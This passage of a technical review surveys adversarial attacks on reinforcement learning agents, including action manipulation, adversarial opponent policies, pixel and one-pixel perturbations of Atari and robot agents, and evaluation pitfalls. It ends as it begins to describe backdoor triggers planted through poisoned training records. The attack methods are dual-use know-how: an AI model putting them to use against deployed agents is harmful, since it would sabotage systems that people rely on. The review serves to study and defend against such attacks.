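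If a neural network replaces the fixed $k$, the formula no longer applies, but a computer can still find the worst attack by dividing the line into 1,000 positions, trying 21 errors at each, and working backwards from the last step of the episode. That takes 21,000 calculations per step. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers, and allowing just 100 values for each gives $10^{22}$ combinations, which is far too many to check.

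The example's controller follows the same rule everywhere, whereas a trained network may behave well in nearly every position and absurdly in a few that were rare in its training. The example is therefore a good test of an attack algorithm but is little help in predicting which mistakes a trained agent will make.

### Measuring what an attacker misses

In *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with learning agents. Their attacker changes the victim's actions during training to make it learn a target policy. If the victim's action is close to the target policy's, the attacker leaves it alone. Otherwise the attacker substitutes the worst action available, so the victim learns that only the target policy works well.

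A black-box attacker has to find the worst action by trial and error. Luo and colleagues' algorithm does this by repeatedly splitting the range of actions in half and concentrating on the parts that seem to lead to low rewards. An attacker that knows the environment completely can calculate the worst action, so it provides a reference for judging this search.

They used three small environments with episodes of ten steps:

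- **Slider:** a slider on a rod earns more for longer moves but must not fall off the end. The target policy keeps it away from the ends.
- **Vehicle:** a vehicle on a square plane earns more the closer it gets to the centre. The target policy keeps it at least one unit away.
- **Five-dimensional vehicle:** the same task with five coordinates instead of two.

The victims in the table used DDPG, PPO or TD3, which are standard learning algorithms. Each figure is the share of test steps in which the victim's action was close to the target policy's, after the longest training Luo and colleagues report.

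| Environment | Victim's algorithm | Attacker with full knowledge | Black-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | DDPG | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Slider | PPO | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Vehicle | DDPG | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| Vehicle | TD3 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Five-dimensional vehicle | DDPG | 88.1% | 64.6% |
| Five-dimensional vehicle | TD3 | 98.3% | 97.4% |

Against the DDPG victim in five dimensions, the black-box attacker reaches 64.6 percent and an attacker with full knowledge reaches 88.1 percent. Much of the black-box attacker's shortfall therefore comes from its search, not from the victim's resistance to attack. It divides each coordinate into nine intervals, which gives 81 regions on the plane and 59,049 in five dimensions. In five dimensions, a million training steps give it an average of only about 17 steps per region.

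That can't be the whole explanation, because the same search worked almost perfectly against TD3. The test was also stricter in five dimensions. Luo and colleagues counted an action as close if it lay within a set distance of the target. Actions within that distance make up about 6 percent of the possible actions for the slider, 8 percent for the vehicle and 0.5 percent in five dimensions.

In a small enough environment, researchers can also prove that an attack is impossible. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) describes a game with a single move. The attacker's agent picks A or B. The victim gets a reward of 1 for picking the same letter, 0 for picking the other, and $r$ for doing nothing. The attacker wants the victim to do nothing. Its best strategy is to pick at random with equal odds, which gives the victim an expected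 reward of 0.5 for guessing. If $r$ is less than 0.5, the victim can always expect more from guessing than from doing nothing, whatever the attacker does. Seeing many attacks fail would not prove this.

Such proofs are hard to extend to larger environments. Mohammadi and colleagues show that deciding whether an attacker can force a given policy in this way is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

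### A human who cannot touch the robot

In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) tested whether an adversarial policy can work when the victim observes very little. In their toy world, Blockland, a robot has to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human walks around on the other side of a road that neither can cross, and the human can affect the robot only by being seen.

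The robot observes 12 numbers. Ten are the coordinates of the robot, the human, the cart and the two boxes, and the other two are the number of boxes each agent is holding. These numbers describe the world completely and exactly, so misperception can't cause the robot to fail.

The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, so the maximum is 6. It loses 0.005 points per step, and the episode ends after 500 steps if the robot hasn't finished. Lim and Soh trained five robots with different random seeds, each for 800,000 steps, alongside a human who chose actions at random. They then trained three attackers against each robot, also for 800,000 steps. The attackers controlled the human and earned whatever the robot lost.

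All five robots scored close to the maximum over 30 test runs each alongside the random human. But their attackers lowered mean returns by up to 126 percent. The robots usually failed by freezing when the human loitered in a small area near the edge of the map. In one typical run, the robot stopped on its way to the second box and stayed there until time ran out. Lim and Soh write that "all three robots" did much worse against at least one of their attackers. They trained five robots, so it is unclear how many were vulnerable.

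A return can fall by more than 100 percent because the time penalty can make it negative. A robot that does nothing for 500 steps scores −2.5. If a robot normally scores about 5.6, a fall of 126 percent takes its mean to about −1.5. A robot that delivers one box and then freezes scores 0.5, so a mean of about −1.5 implies that the robot delivered no boxes in at least two thirds of the runs. The percentage means little on its own, since a larger time penalty would have made it larger.

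The attacks also worked on robots that the attackers had not trained against. One attacker trained against the fourth robot lowered the third robot's mean return by 6.05 points. It also did more damage to the second robot than an attacker trained against that robot. An attacker may therefore not need access to its victim. However, these robots were easy targets for transfer, since they shared a learning algorithm, a network design and a training partner, and so probably had similar gaps in their training.

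### What the robots had not seen

The human's position is irrelevant to the task, so a perfect robot would ignore it. Lim and Soh examined the weights that connect the human's coordinates to the rest of the robot's network and found that training had not reduced these weights to zero, so the robots had not learned to ignore the human.

The random human also covered very little of the map during training. A human that chooses at random among six actions, four of which are moves, typically ends up only about 18 steps from its starting point after 500 actions. Lim and Soh therefore trained new robots alongside a human that walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another. This human would typically end up about 74 steps away if the map had no edges, and it covered much more of the accessible area.

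The effect disappeared with the new robots. When Lim and Soh paired all five with all 15 attackers, the lowest mean return was 5.27, compared with about 5.6 alongside the random human. The weights on the human's position still weren't zero, so the robots had apparently learned to respond sensibly to the human wherever it stood. It is unclear from the paper whether the attackers had trained against these new robots. If they had not, the result shows robustness to old attacks but not necessarily to new ones.

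The study has no baseline in which the human stands still in a randomly chosen corner, so it is possible that almost any unfamiliar position would have frozen the robots.

The Blockland result suggests that an adversarial policy can succeed without a large observation, since the attacker effectively controls two numbers, the human's coordinates, and still makes a good robot fail. This qualifies the claim that such policies depend on many dimensions, which one might infer from Gleave and colleagues' finding that humanoids were more vulnerable than ants. But Lim and Soh didn't vary the number of dimensions, so their result doesn't show that extra ones make no difference.

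The share of possible observations that the victim sees in training could explain both findings. If each coordinate can take ten values, the human has 100 possible positions, and a wandering training partner can visit them all. In Sumo Humans, 24 numbers describe an opponent's joints, so ten values for each give $10^{24}$ combinations, and a training partner can show the victim only a tiny fraction of them. A large observation would then matter because it is harder to cover in training, but a small one would still be dangerous if the training partner covered it badly. Lim and Soh warn that full coverage may be infeasible in more complex settings.

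Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspect that a victim retrained against one adversary stays vulnerable to new ones for a similar reason: it has trained against too few kinds of adversary. So they train the victim against a varied population of opponents.

### Steering a point and a car

Simple navigation tasks are also useful for studying perturbed actions. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) compared two tasks in which the victim chooses two numbers at each step and tries to reach a goal at a random location. In Point-Goal, the victim is a simple robot that drives forwards or backwards and turns. In Car-Goal, it has two separately driven wheels and a third that rolls freely.

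The attacker learns by reinforcement learning how to perturb these two numbers to steer the victim to a different goal. This is harder than falsifying observations, because the victim still sees its true position and corrects its course at the next step.

Lee and colleagues trained five attackers for each version of the experiment and tested each over ten episodes of 1,000 steps. Whenever the victim reached either goal, a new pair appeared. The table gives the mean number of goals reached per episode when the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart.

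| Task | What the attacker observes | Attacker's goals | Victim's own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | Victim's actions and distance to the attacker's goal | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Point-Goal | The same, plus the victim's observations | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Car-Goal | Victim's actions and distance to the attacker's goal | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Car-Goal | The same, plus the victim's observations | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The better attacker reaches its goal about half as often with the car as with the point. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the car's more complex dynamics, which make it harder to work out the right perturbation. Both tasks have the same number of action dimensions, so that number would not have predicted the difference.

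However, the results vary widely. The car's average of 5.5 has a standard deviation of 5.5. Four of the five better attackers learned to earn high rewards in Point-Goal, but only two made clear progress in Car-Goal. The lower average therefore partly reflects failed training runs, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

Lee and colleagues trained 15 more pairs of victim and attacker in Car-Goal and found that victims that often drove or turned at full power were harder to steer. With only five victims per task, some of the gap between the point and the car could come from how often those victims used full power.

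Giving the attacker more information made it less successful in both tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that the victim's actions already contain what the attacker needs, so the extra information only adds noise to its learning.

### Pushing and chasing

Mohammadi and colleagues also built two games called Push, in which the attacker controls another agent while the victim learns. In the one-dimensional game, both agents move along a line five units long, with a goal three units from the left end. The victim starts to the left of the goal and the attacker's agent to the right, and they can't pass each other. The victim loses points according to its squared distance from the goal. The attacker wants the victim to learn to stop between 0.25 and 0.75 units short of the goal.

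In the two-dimensional game, the victim can walk around the other agent, so Mohammadi and colleagues added a penalty of 20 points for each step that the victim spends too close to it. The one- and two-dimensional games therefore differ in their rewards as well as their number of dimensions, and comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of dimensionality.

Their attack trains a model of the victim alongside the attacker and penalises the attacker for departing from its agent's normal behaviour, which is to go to the goal and stay there. When they gave enough weight to success, this attack came closer to its aim than random movement or simple hand-written strategies did. A version in which the model of the victim kept its random starting weights did worse on the line but about equally well on the plane, so the parts of an attack that matter differ even between two such similar games.

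Because the games are small, Mohammadi and colleagues could train five attackers for each setting and five new victims against each attacker. With 25 victims per setting, we can judge how much the result depends on chance much better than with the one to four victims in each wrestling contest.

Particle worlds simulate teams of simple agents moving on a plane. In *SUB-PLAY* (2024), Ma, Dai and colleagues attack a team of predators that has learned to catch faster prey. The attacker controls the prey, which can see only some of the predators. The attacker trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators and shares experience among these policies, since some cases are too rare to provide enough data on their own.

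Ma and colleagues scored the predators by combining how often they caught the prey with how often they collided with it. The attack cut this score to 52–59 percent of its normal level, depending on what blocked the prey's view. But the normal level is a weak baseline, because it was measured with prey that move at a fixed speed and change direction only after a collision. Any prey that had learned to run away should do better.

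Two other comparisons are more informative. Both come from games with two prey and three predators, in which each predator was hidden a quarter of the time. Trained predators caught prey trained by self-play in 92 percent of episodes but caught the attacker's prey in only 58 percent. Hand-written predators caught the attacker's prey more often than the baseline prey, in 31 percent of episodes compared with 26 percent. The attack therefore seems to exploit something specific to the trained predators.

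But the prey's behaviour looks quite sensible. They run to the edge of the map at full speed and then dodge the predators. The attack works even when the prey can't see any predators. It is hard to say whether the prey are confusing the predators or just escaping well. The contorted opponent in You Shall Not Pass is easier to interpret, because lying on the ground would not normally stop a runner.

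### How simple can an environment be?

The case for toy environments is largely that they need less computation. Lim and Soh's attackers needed 800,000 training steps, 25 times fewer than the wrestling adversaries, and their robots needed at least 850 times fewer than the wrestlers. Ma and colleagues trained their attackers in an average of 25 or 46 minutes, depending on the learning algorithm, on servers with ordinary processors. This let them test 100 combinations of team size, learning algorithm and restricted view. Training the predators they attacked took much longer, 18 or 32 hours on average, so new victims can be slow to train even in a particle world.

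The main objection to simple worlds is that they may not allow enough variety in behaviour. Mohammadi and colleagues tested their Push attack in a world with nine states, where both agents choose only between left and right, and found no significant difference between Push and the simpler methods. Such a world can confirm that an attack runs correctly, but it can't show which of several attacks is best.

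Researchers may also have to modify a toy environment before an attack succeeds. In *Defenses Against Adversarial Policies* (2021), Czempin reports that some low-dimensional environments were especially susceptible to adversarial policies, while others needed slight modifications. An attack in a modified environment shows that the weakness exists, but not how common it is.

One project tried to protect the runner in You Shall Not Pass by alternately training it and its opponents, and the author named the lack of simple environments as a bottleneck. MuJoCo robots can behave in enough different ways to allow adversarial policies, but they are high-dimensional and hard to simulate. The author called for environments complex enough to allow such policies yet simple enough to train in quickly. Ma and colleagues similarly found only two suitable environments for teams with a restricted view.

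Blockland partly answers that call, since it is fast and allows an attack that works only through what the victim observes. But its robot can't lose its balance, so a wrong step delays it only a little, whereas a few badly chosen torques in You Shall Not Pass can topple the runner and end its chances. A toy environment without this instability may fail to reveal attacks that turn a brief mistake into a permanent failure. Gymnasium's classic control tasks, which include balancing a pole on a cart, would add instability with only a few observed numbers. Lim and Soh mention early signs that their attack also works in this group of tasks, but they give no figures.

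## What changes when the agent sees images?

When an agent sees images, an attacker can change thousands of input values instead of a dozen. Damaging changes usually exist, but an attacker can easily miss them, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the agent is robust. Successful attacks are also harder to interpret. Some need access that no physical attacker would have, some do little more damage than random noise, and some may exploit a quirk shared by a whole family of games.

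### Why researchers started with games

A policy that plays Atari has almost the same form as an image classifier. It takes in pixels and outputs a score for each of up to 18 joystick moves. By 2017 researchers could already fool classifiers with little compute by using the gradient, which shows how much each pixel affects the output. Huang and colleagues needed few changes to apply the same method to policies.

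One difference is that a classifier's training images come with correct answers, while a game screen does not. Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy's favourite action, $a^*$, is the correct one. The attacker then tries to increase

$$J(x) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$$

which grows as the policy gives $a^*$ less probability. Finding the worst perturbation exactly would be expensive, so the fast gradient sign method treats $J$ as linear near the current screen:

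$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x)$$

As with any weighted sum, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises $J$, which gives $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient, so the attack takes little compute even for images.

A policy trained with DQN estimates the value of each action and always picks the one with the highest value. A tiny change to the screen rarely alters which action that is, so the gradient needed for the attack is almost always zero. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the values into probabilities to compute the attack, but the victim still chose the highest-valued action during play.

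"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" trained five policies for each combination of four games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and three learning algorithms. It attacked up to three of the best policies from each combination and averaged each result over ten episodes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of size $\epsilon = 0.001$ often cut the score by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable. Perturbations computed for one policy also harmed others trained on the same game, but the effect was weaker, especially when the other policy was trained with a different algorithm.

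Huang and colleagues also let the attacker concentrate the same total change in a few pixels, which did the most damage. In one Pong example, the attacker paints a fake ball below the real one, so the policy moves the paddle to the wrong place. The fake ball changes what the picture shows, whereas a change of 0.001 per pixel leaves it looking the same.

### Changing one pixel

In *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) took this idea to its limit by letting the attacker change only one pixel, to any shade of grey. The attacker cannot inspect the victim's network, but it can submit a screen and read the probability of each action. A genetic algorithm starts with ten candidate changes, keeps the best, recombines and mutates them, and stops when the victim's most probable action changes or after 400 evaluations.

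The attacker also chooses when to act, perturbing only the frames in which the victim strongly prefers one action. In Pong, these tend to be frames where the ball is close to the paddle.

Qu and colleagues tested policies from four learning algorithms on six Atari games, with 30 runs for each setting. In Breakout, changing one pixel out of 7,056 lowered the scores of all four policies by more than half. The DQN policy's score fell from 224 to 13.7 after the attacker changed a pixel in only six frames on average. In most of the games, changing four pixels was enough to ruin almost any policy.

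The rules of Breakout make the six frames less surprising. A player has five lives and loses one for each missed ball, so a few well-timed mistakes end the game. The result shows that the policy is fragile at critical moments, but the rules also make each mistake at those moments a large loss.

Later work on image classifiers suggests that the results of such tests depend heavily on the search method. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes every attack of this kind as a local search over which pixels to change and what values to give them. On classifiers trained to resist changes to a few pixels, one existing attack left 75 to 84 percent of images unbroken, while a random search left 35 to 61 percent. The standard evaluation therefore runs three attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. Qu and colleagues used only a genetic algorithm, so in a game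 where it needed four pixels, a better search might have needed fewer.

### Robot tasks in pixel form

Researchers usually attack simulated robots through their state vectors, the lists of joint positions and velocities. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead attacks robots that receive images. It uses five MuJoCo tasks and victims trained with DrQ-SAC, which learns from slightly altered copies of each image. The attacker may change each of the 3 × 84 × 84 = 21,168 colour values by at most eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The attacker can observe images, actions and rewards, but not the victim's network.

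SEBA, their attack, has three parts:

- A **shadow critic** learns to estimate how much reward the victim will collect while under attack. It provides the gradient that the attacker can't get from the victim.
- A **generator** turns each image into a perturbation. It learns to lower the critic's estimate while fooling another network that tries to tell perturbed images from clean ones.
- A **world model** learns to predict the next image and reward, so the attacker can practise on imagined steps. Without it, the attack was about as strong but needed 800,000 steps in the simulator instead of 160,000.

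Huang, Jin and colleagues compared SEBA with eight other attacks. The table shows the victim's mean reward over ten random seeds for some of them. MAD, from Zhang and colleagues, uses the victim's gradient to push each action as far as possible from the one the victim would have taken. SimBA and Square try random changes to the image and keep those that seem to help. OPTIMAL and PA-AD both use reinforcement learning to plan an attack over many steps.

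| Task | No attack | MAD | SimBA | Square | PA-AD | OPTIMAL | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 29 | 52 | 183 | 147 | 272 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 150 | 69 | 752 | 324 | 631 | 36 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 39 | 33 | 258 | 186 | 326 | 17 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 26 | 2.7 | 871 | 45 | 593 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 652 | 25 | 332 | 1.3 |

On Reacher Hard, in which an arm must touch a small target, the victim still scores 593 points under the OPTIMAL attack but only 0.3 under SEBA. Huang, Jin and colleagues conclude that attacks designed for vectors degrade when the victim sees images. That is clearly true of OPTIMAL, but MAD, also designed for vectors, nearly matches SEBA on Hopper Stand. The important difference seems to be how an attack searches. MAD follows the victim's gradient, while OPTIMAL must learn by trial and error how to perturb 21,168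 input values.

Square and SimBA show even more clearly why relying on one attack is dangerous. Both query the same victim without seeing its network, under the same limit. On Reacher Hard, Square has no measurable effect, while SimBA ruins the victim's performance.

The study has no random-noise baseline. Square's failure on Reacher Hard partly makes up for this, because it shows that the victim agent there can tolerate some changes of up to 8/255. The missing baseline matters more on Hopper Stand, where six of the nine attacks cut the reward below 10, so the task hardly separates good attacks from mediocre ones.

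SEBA can also steer a victim. Huang, Jin and colleagues picked one of the walker's six torques and tried to keep it within a band covering a tenth of its range. SEBA succeeded in 91 percent of steps, and an ordinary gradient attack succeeded in 37 percent. They don't report how often the torque falls in that band without an attack, so we can't tell how much of either figure is due to the attack.

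### Why a failed attack may be a weak search

OPTIMAL treats the attack as a reinforcement learning problem in which the attacker's action is the whole perturbation. The optimal solution to this problem is the strongest possible attack, hence the name. But the attacker must choose one number for every number the victim observes. When the victim sees images, this means changing thousands of pixels, and random changes to that many pixels give the attacker very little information per attempt.

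Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, designed PA-AD so that the attacker's learning problem does not grow with the number of pixels. The attacker has two parts: a "director" that learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the victim's behaviour, and an "actor" that uses the victim's gradient to find a perturbation that pushes it that way. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 moves. The paper proves that the best director still produces the strongest possible attack.

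Both methods were tested on images and on vectors, and both got the same number of training steps on Atari. OPTIMAL is called SA-RL in these tests. The victim agents in these rows were trained with standard methods.

| Victim | Observation | $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | OPTIMAL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (DQN) | image | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner (DQN) | image | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 0 |
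| Alien (DQN) | image | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Hopper | 11 numbers | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 160 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 numbers | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 numbers | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | −2,580 |

OPTIMAL is a strong attack when the agent observes vectors, and it even beats PA-AD on HalfCheetah. When the agent sees images, OPTIMAL does about as well as random noise. PA-AD makes the Pong victim lose every point within the same perturbation limit, so the victim is not robust, and OPTIMAL failed to find damaging perturbations that existed.

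The far smaller limits on images probably don't explain OPTIMAL's failure. Huang, Jin and colleagues also attacked Atari players, with their usual limit of 8/255. OPTIMAL left the Pong score at 18 out of 21, while PA-AD lowered it to −21 and SEBA to 3.

PA-AD therefore beats SEBA on Atari but loses to it on the robot tasks, possibly because of how Huang, Jin and colleagues adapted PA-AD. They gave it the same generator design as SEBA and describe it as searching the space of all 21,168 pixel changes, which its director was meant to avoid. If their version did search that space, its results on the robot tasks are weak evidence about the original method.

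An attack can also fail because it plans only one step ahead. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small grid in which the victim has to pass through one square to reach either a prize or a trap. An attack that always pushes the victim away from its favourite action keeps it out of that square, so the victim misses the prize but never reaches the trap. The best attack would leave the victim alone at first, then mislead it into the trap.

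One attack first trains a "deceptive" policy to get the lowest score it can, leaving the images unchanged. It then perturbs each image so that the victim imitates this policy. A DQN agent that normally scored 509 in Space Invaders scored between 80 and 190 under the one-step attacks and 0 under this one.

Better searches have also defeated victims trained to resist attacks. An Ant trained by Zhang and colleagues' method kept a return of 2,511 under OPTIMAL, but Sun, Zheng and colleagues reduced it to −1,296 with PA-AD. This victim observed a vector, so searches can be weak even without images, although images make weak searches more likely.

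### A victim with a memory

The victim's design matters too. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that combines each new image with an internal memory of earlier ones. Without an attack, it scored 952 on Walker Walk, almost the same as the DrQ-SAC victim on the task of the same name. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of 24/255, three times as large as in the SEBA tests, yet MAD lowered DreamerV3's score by only 2 percent, compared with 84 percent for the DrQ-SAC victim.

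Wang and colleagues explain that MAD's perturbations change abruptly from frame to frame, so the memory averages them out. Their attack first collects many damaging perturbations and finds 32 patterns that capture most of what they have in common. It then searches only combinations of those patterns and makes the perturbation change gradually. This lowered the score by 26 percent, while adding a single fixed perturbation to every frame lowered it by 23 percent.

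The useful search space was therefore tiny compared with the 12,288 values in each image. DreamerV3's robustness is less clear. The best attack leaves it with about 700 points, but it would have looked nearly immune if tested only with MAD, and a future attack may outperform CIVA just as CIVA outperformed MAD. Wang and colleagues also allowed only a few gradient steps per image, which may explain some of MAD's weakness.

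### Changes that no physical attacker could make

A perturbation limit meant to keep an attack inconspicuous can permit changes that could never pass through a camera. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change of 0.001 that halved many scores in the 2017 experiments is a quarter of a step, and Huang and colleagues note that it disappears when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. The Pong perturbation in Sun, Zheng and colleagues' tests is a twentieth of a step. To use it, an attacker would have to write decimal numbers directly into the network's input, bypassing the camera and the image file.

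Larger perturbations survive storage but still may not resemble anything the environment can produce. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a driving simulator. An ordinary gradient attack that changes each pixel by up to 15/255 covers the image in visible noise but leaves the pedestrians where they were. Some defences restore the original scene with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that these defences look strong because the attacks barely change what the image shows.

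One attack uses a diffusion model trained to produce plausible false images that fit what the agent has already seen. In one example, it removes the pedestrians from images of a crossing, so the car drives on. The attack broke the defences it was tested against and lowered rewards by more than half in various environments.

Although these images are more realistic, the attacker is not, because it needs access to the true state of the world at every moment and to the victim's policy, as well as control of the camera feed. An attacker with that much control could also display a backdoor trigger. Printed-patch attacks on camera-guided robot arms assume a less powerful attacker, since someone can physically put a patch in front of the camera.

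Qu and colleagues suggest that a sticker on a road sign could act like the pixels their attack changes. But their attacker picks a new pixel and shade for each frame, while a sticker stays in place. Fixed perturbations, like the one that worked against DreamerV3, are somewhat closer to the effect a mark on a camera lens might have.

### When random noise does as well

*Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues) studies an attacker that has recordings of 500 episodes but no access to the victim's network, learning algorithm or training environment. The attacker trains a model on the recordings to predict the victim's next actions, with about 90 percent accuracy on average. The attacker then computes perturbations against this model and applies them to the victim.

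These perturbations lowered scores no more than random noise of the same size. This was true in Space Invaders and Pong, where the agent sees images, and also in Cartpole, where it balances a pole and observes four numbers. So the cause is probably the attacker's poor information, not the images. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their model is inaccurate in situations missing from the recordings, which are the situations an attack creates. They call the lack of a noise baseline in earlier studies a serious flaw.

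The effect of noise depends on the victim as well as the game. The table gives results from Qiaoben and colleagues, who averaged five episodes for each entry. The last column shows the lowest score under any of their attacks. DQN, A2C and PPO are the algorithms used to train the victims.

| Game | Victim | No attack | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | DQN | 509 | 217 | 0 |
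| Space Invaders | A2C | 634 | 459 | 27 |
| Space Invaders | PPO | 952 | 769 | 166 |
| Beam Rider | DQN | 2,252 | 976 | 7 |
| Beam Rider | A2C | 15,222 | 14,939 | 188 |
| Beam Rider | PPO | 1,873 | 1,788 | 365 |

In Beam Rider, noise of the same size lowers the DQN victim's score by 57 percent and the A2C victim's by 2 percent. A baseline measured on one victim therefore can't be used for another, even in the same game.

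One of the weaker attacks left the DQN agent playing Space Invaders with 190 points, only 27 fewer than noise did. That gap could easily be due to chance, since there were five episodes and their scores varied widely.

### Weaknesses shared across games

Researchers often test an attack on several Atari games to show that it works generally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) found that these games may not be independent tests. Korkmaz took one random frame from one game, computed a small perturbation that changed the policy's action there, and added the same perturbation to every frame of a different game.

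The perturbation was small enough that random noise of the same size did almost no harm. Korkmaz measured harm on a scale where 0 is the normal score and 1 is the score from always choosing the worst action. The table shows the harm from perturbations taken from another game and computed by two standard methods. The elastic-net method favours perturbations concentrated on fewer pixels.

| Game under attack | Random noise | Carlini–Wagner method | Elastic-net method |
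|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Road Runner | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| James Bond | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Time Pilot | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Some adversarial directions are clearly shared across games, but whether an experiment reveals them depends on how it computes the perturbation. A perturbation from another game harms every victim far more than noise does when it is computed with the elastic-net method, but one computed with the Carlini–Wagner method does no more harm than noise in three of the six games.

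In the game James Bond, a fixed perturbation computed from a single frame did more harm (0.61) than a fresh one computed for every frame (0.10). The fixed perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. The fresh ones pushed it towards different actions, and many of those mistakes did little damage.

Korkmaz argues that the weaknesses come from the training environments, because agents learn to rely on patterns in the games that help them choose actions but that tiny changes can alter. Policies trained to resist attacks had some of the same weaknesses. A perturbation from an ordinary Crazy Climber policy did 55% of the maximum harm to a resistant Road Runner policy.

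This evidence doesn't settle where the weaknesses come from. The victims were all DQN variants, and the games all run on the same console. Similar networks trained on similarly processed screens could develop similar weaknesses even if the games shared no such patterns. Korkmaz reports consistent results across different DQN designs, so the exact network layout is a less likely cause. A stronger test would transfer perturbations between Atari and an environment with different graphics. Until someone does this, success on six Atari games is weaker evidence of generality than success on six unrelated tasks would be.

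### Choosing between pixels and vectors

*dm_control* can present the same task as numbers or as images, so a researcher can switch between them without changing the robot or its reward. Numerical observations usually take less computation. Qiaoben and colleagues needed up to three days to train each DQN victim on Atari and used existing victims for the MuJoCo robots. Training their deceptive policies took a million steps on Atari and 1,000 on the robots. Computing the perturbations took less than a minute per episode for the robots and up to ten minutes for the Atari game Beam Rider.

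Which attack on images uses the fewest resources depends on which resource is counted. SimBA needs no training but queries the victim 400 times per step, or 400,000 times in an episode of 1,000 steps. SEBA uses 800,000 queries in training, as many as SimBA uses in two such episodes, and none afterwards. Its world model reduces the number of simulator steps needed but is itself a large network to train. Training it is worthwhile when interaction with the victim's environment is scarce, but less so when the simulator is fast and free.

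A perturbation limit has a more consistent meaning for images than for state vectors. A limit of 8/255 allows the same brightness change in every pixel, and anyone can look at the result and judge whether it is noticeable. A state vector mixes units, so a limit of 0.075 applied directly to Hopper's observation allows an error of 7.5 centimetres in the torso's height and about 4 degrees in a joint angle. If a researcher first rescales each number by how much it varies in training, the same limit allows a different error for each sensor, and those errors may differ between victims.

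An error in a vector is easier to relate to a physical fault than an error in an image. A joint sensor can plausibly be wrong by 4 degrees, but a faint pattern over 21,168 colour values usually doesn't match any robot pose or ordinary camera fault. An image limit is therefore more useful for judging whether a person would notice the attack, while a vector limit can be more useful for working out which faulty sensor could cause it.

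The number alone isn't enough to compare studies in either case. The square-root argument implies that an attacker who controls more inputs may need a smaller change to each. Researchers also choose limits partly by their effects. Wang and colleagues, for example, chose 24/255 because much smaller changes barely harmed the agent. On the Atari game Freeway, PA-AD cut the score from 34 to 9 with a limit of 0.0003 in one study and from 34 to 6 with a limit about 100 times larger in another. The victim agents were different, so we can't attribute the small difference between the final scores to the limit.

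Pixel tests are also harder to repeat exactly, because an image adds choices that a vector doesn't have. Huang, Jin and colleagues used images of 84 by 84 pixels and Wang and colleagues used 64 by 64, so even their versions of Walker Walk differ. Someone repeating either test needs to know the resolution, camera position, colour processing, number of frames the agent sees at once and simulator version.

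The simplest remedy is to attack a victim that others can download, as Qu and colleagues did with policies from a public collection. To isolate the effect of images, researchers would have to train victims on vector and image versions of the same task and attack them with equally well-tuned methods. None of the comparisons above does this. For example, when OPTIMAL succeeds on a vector and fails on an image, the victim and the perturbation limit also differ.

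## How do a task's rewards and rules decide whether an attack works?

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to make a bad action look good to an agent during training. The difficulty depends on how much reward the agent loses by taking that action and how much the attacker can offer for it, and the task affects both. Researchers have run the same few backdoor attacks in many environments, with success rates from almost zero to 100 percent. The tasks' rewards and rules seem to explain much of this variation, though researchers have tested only some of the possible causes.

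### Tying a trigger to an action

An agent in training learns from a record of its observations, actions and rewards. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, to the observations in a small share of the recorded steps. The attacker then alters the record so that one chosen action, the target action, seems to earn a high reward whenever the trigger is visible. The attacker leaves the other steps unchanged, so the agent also learns its normal task and its owner has little reason to suspect an attack.

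Three attacks alter the record in different ways:

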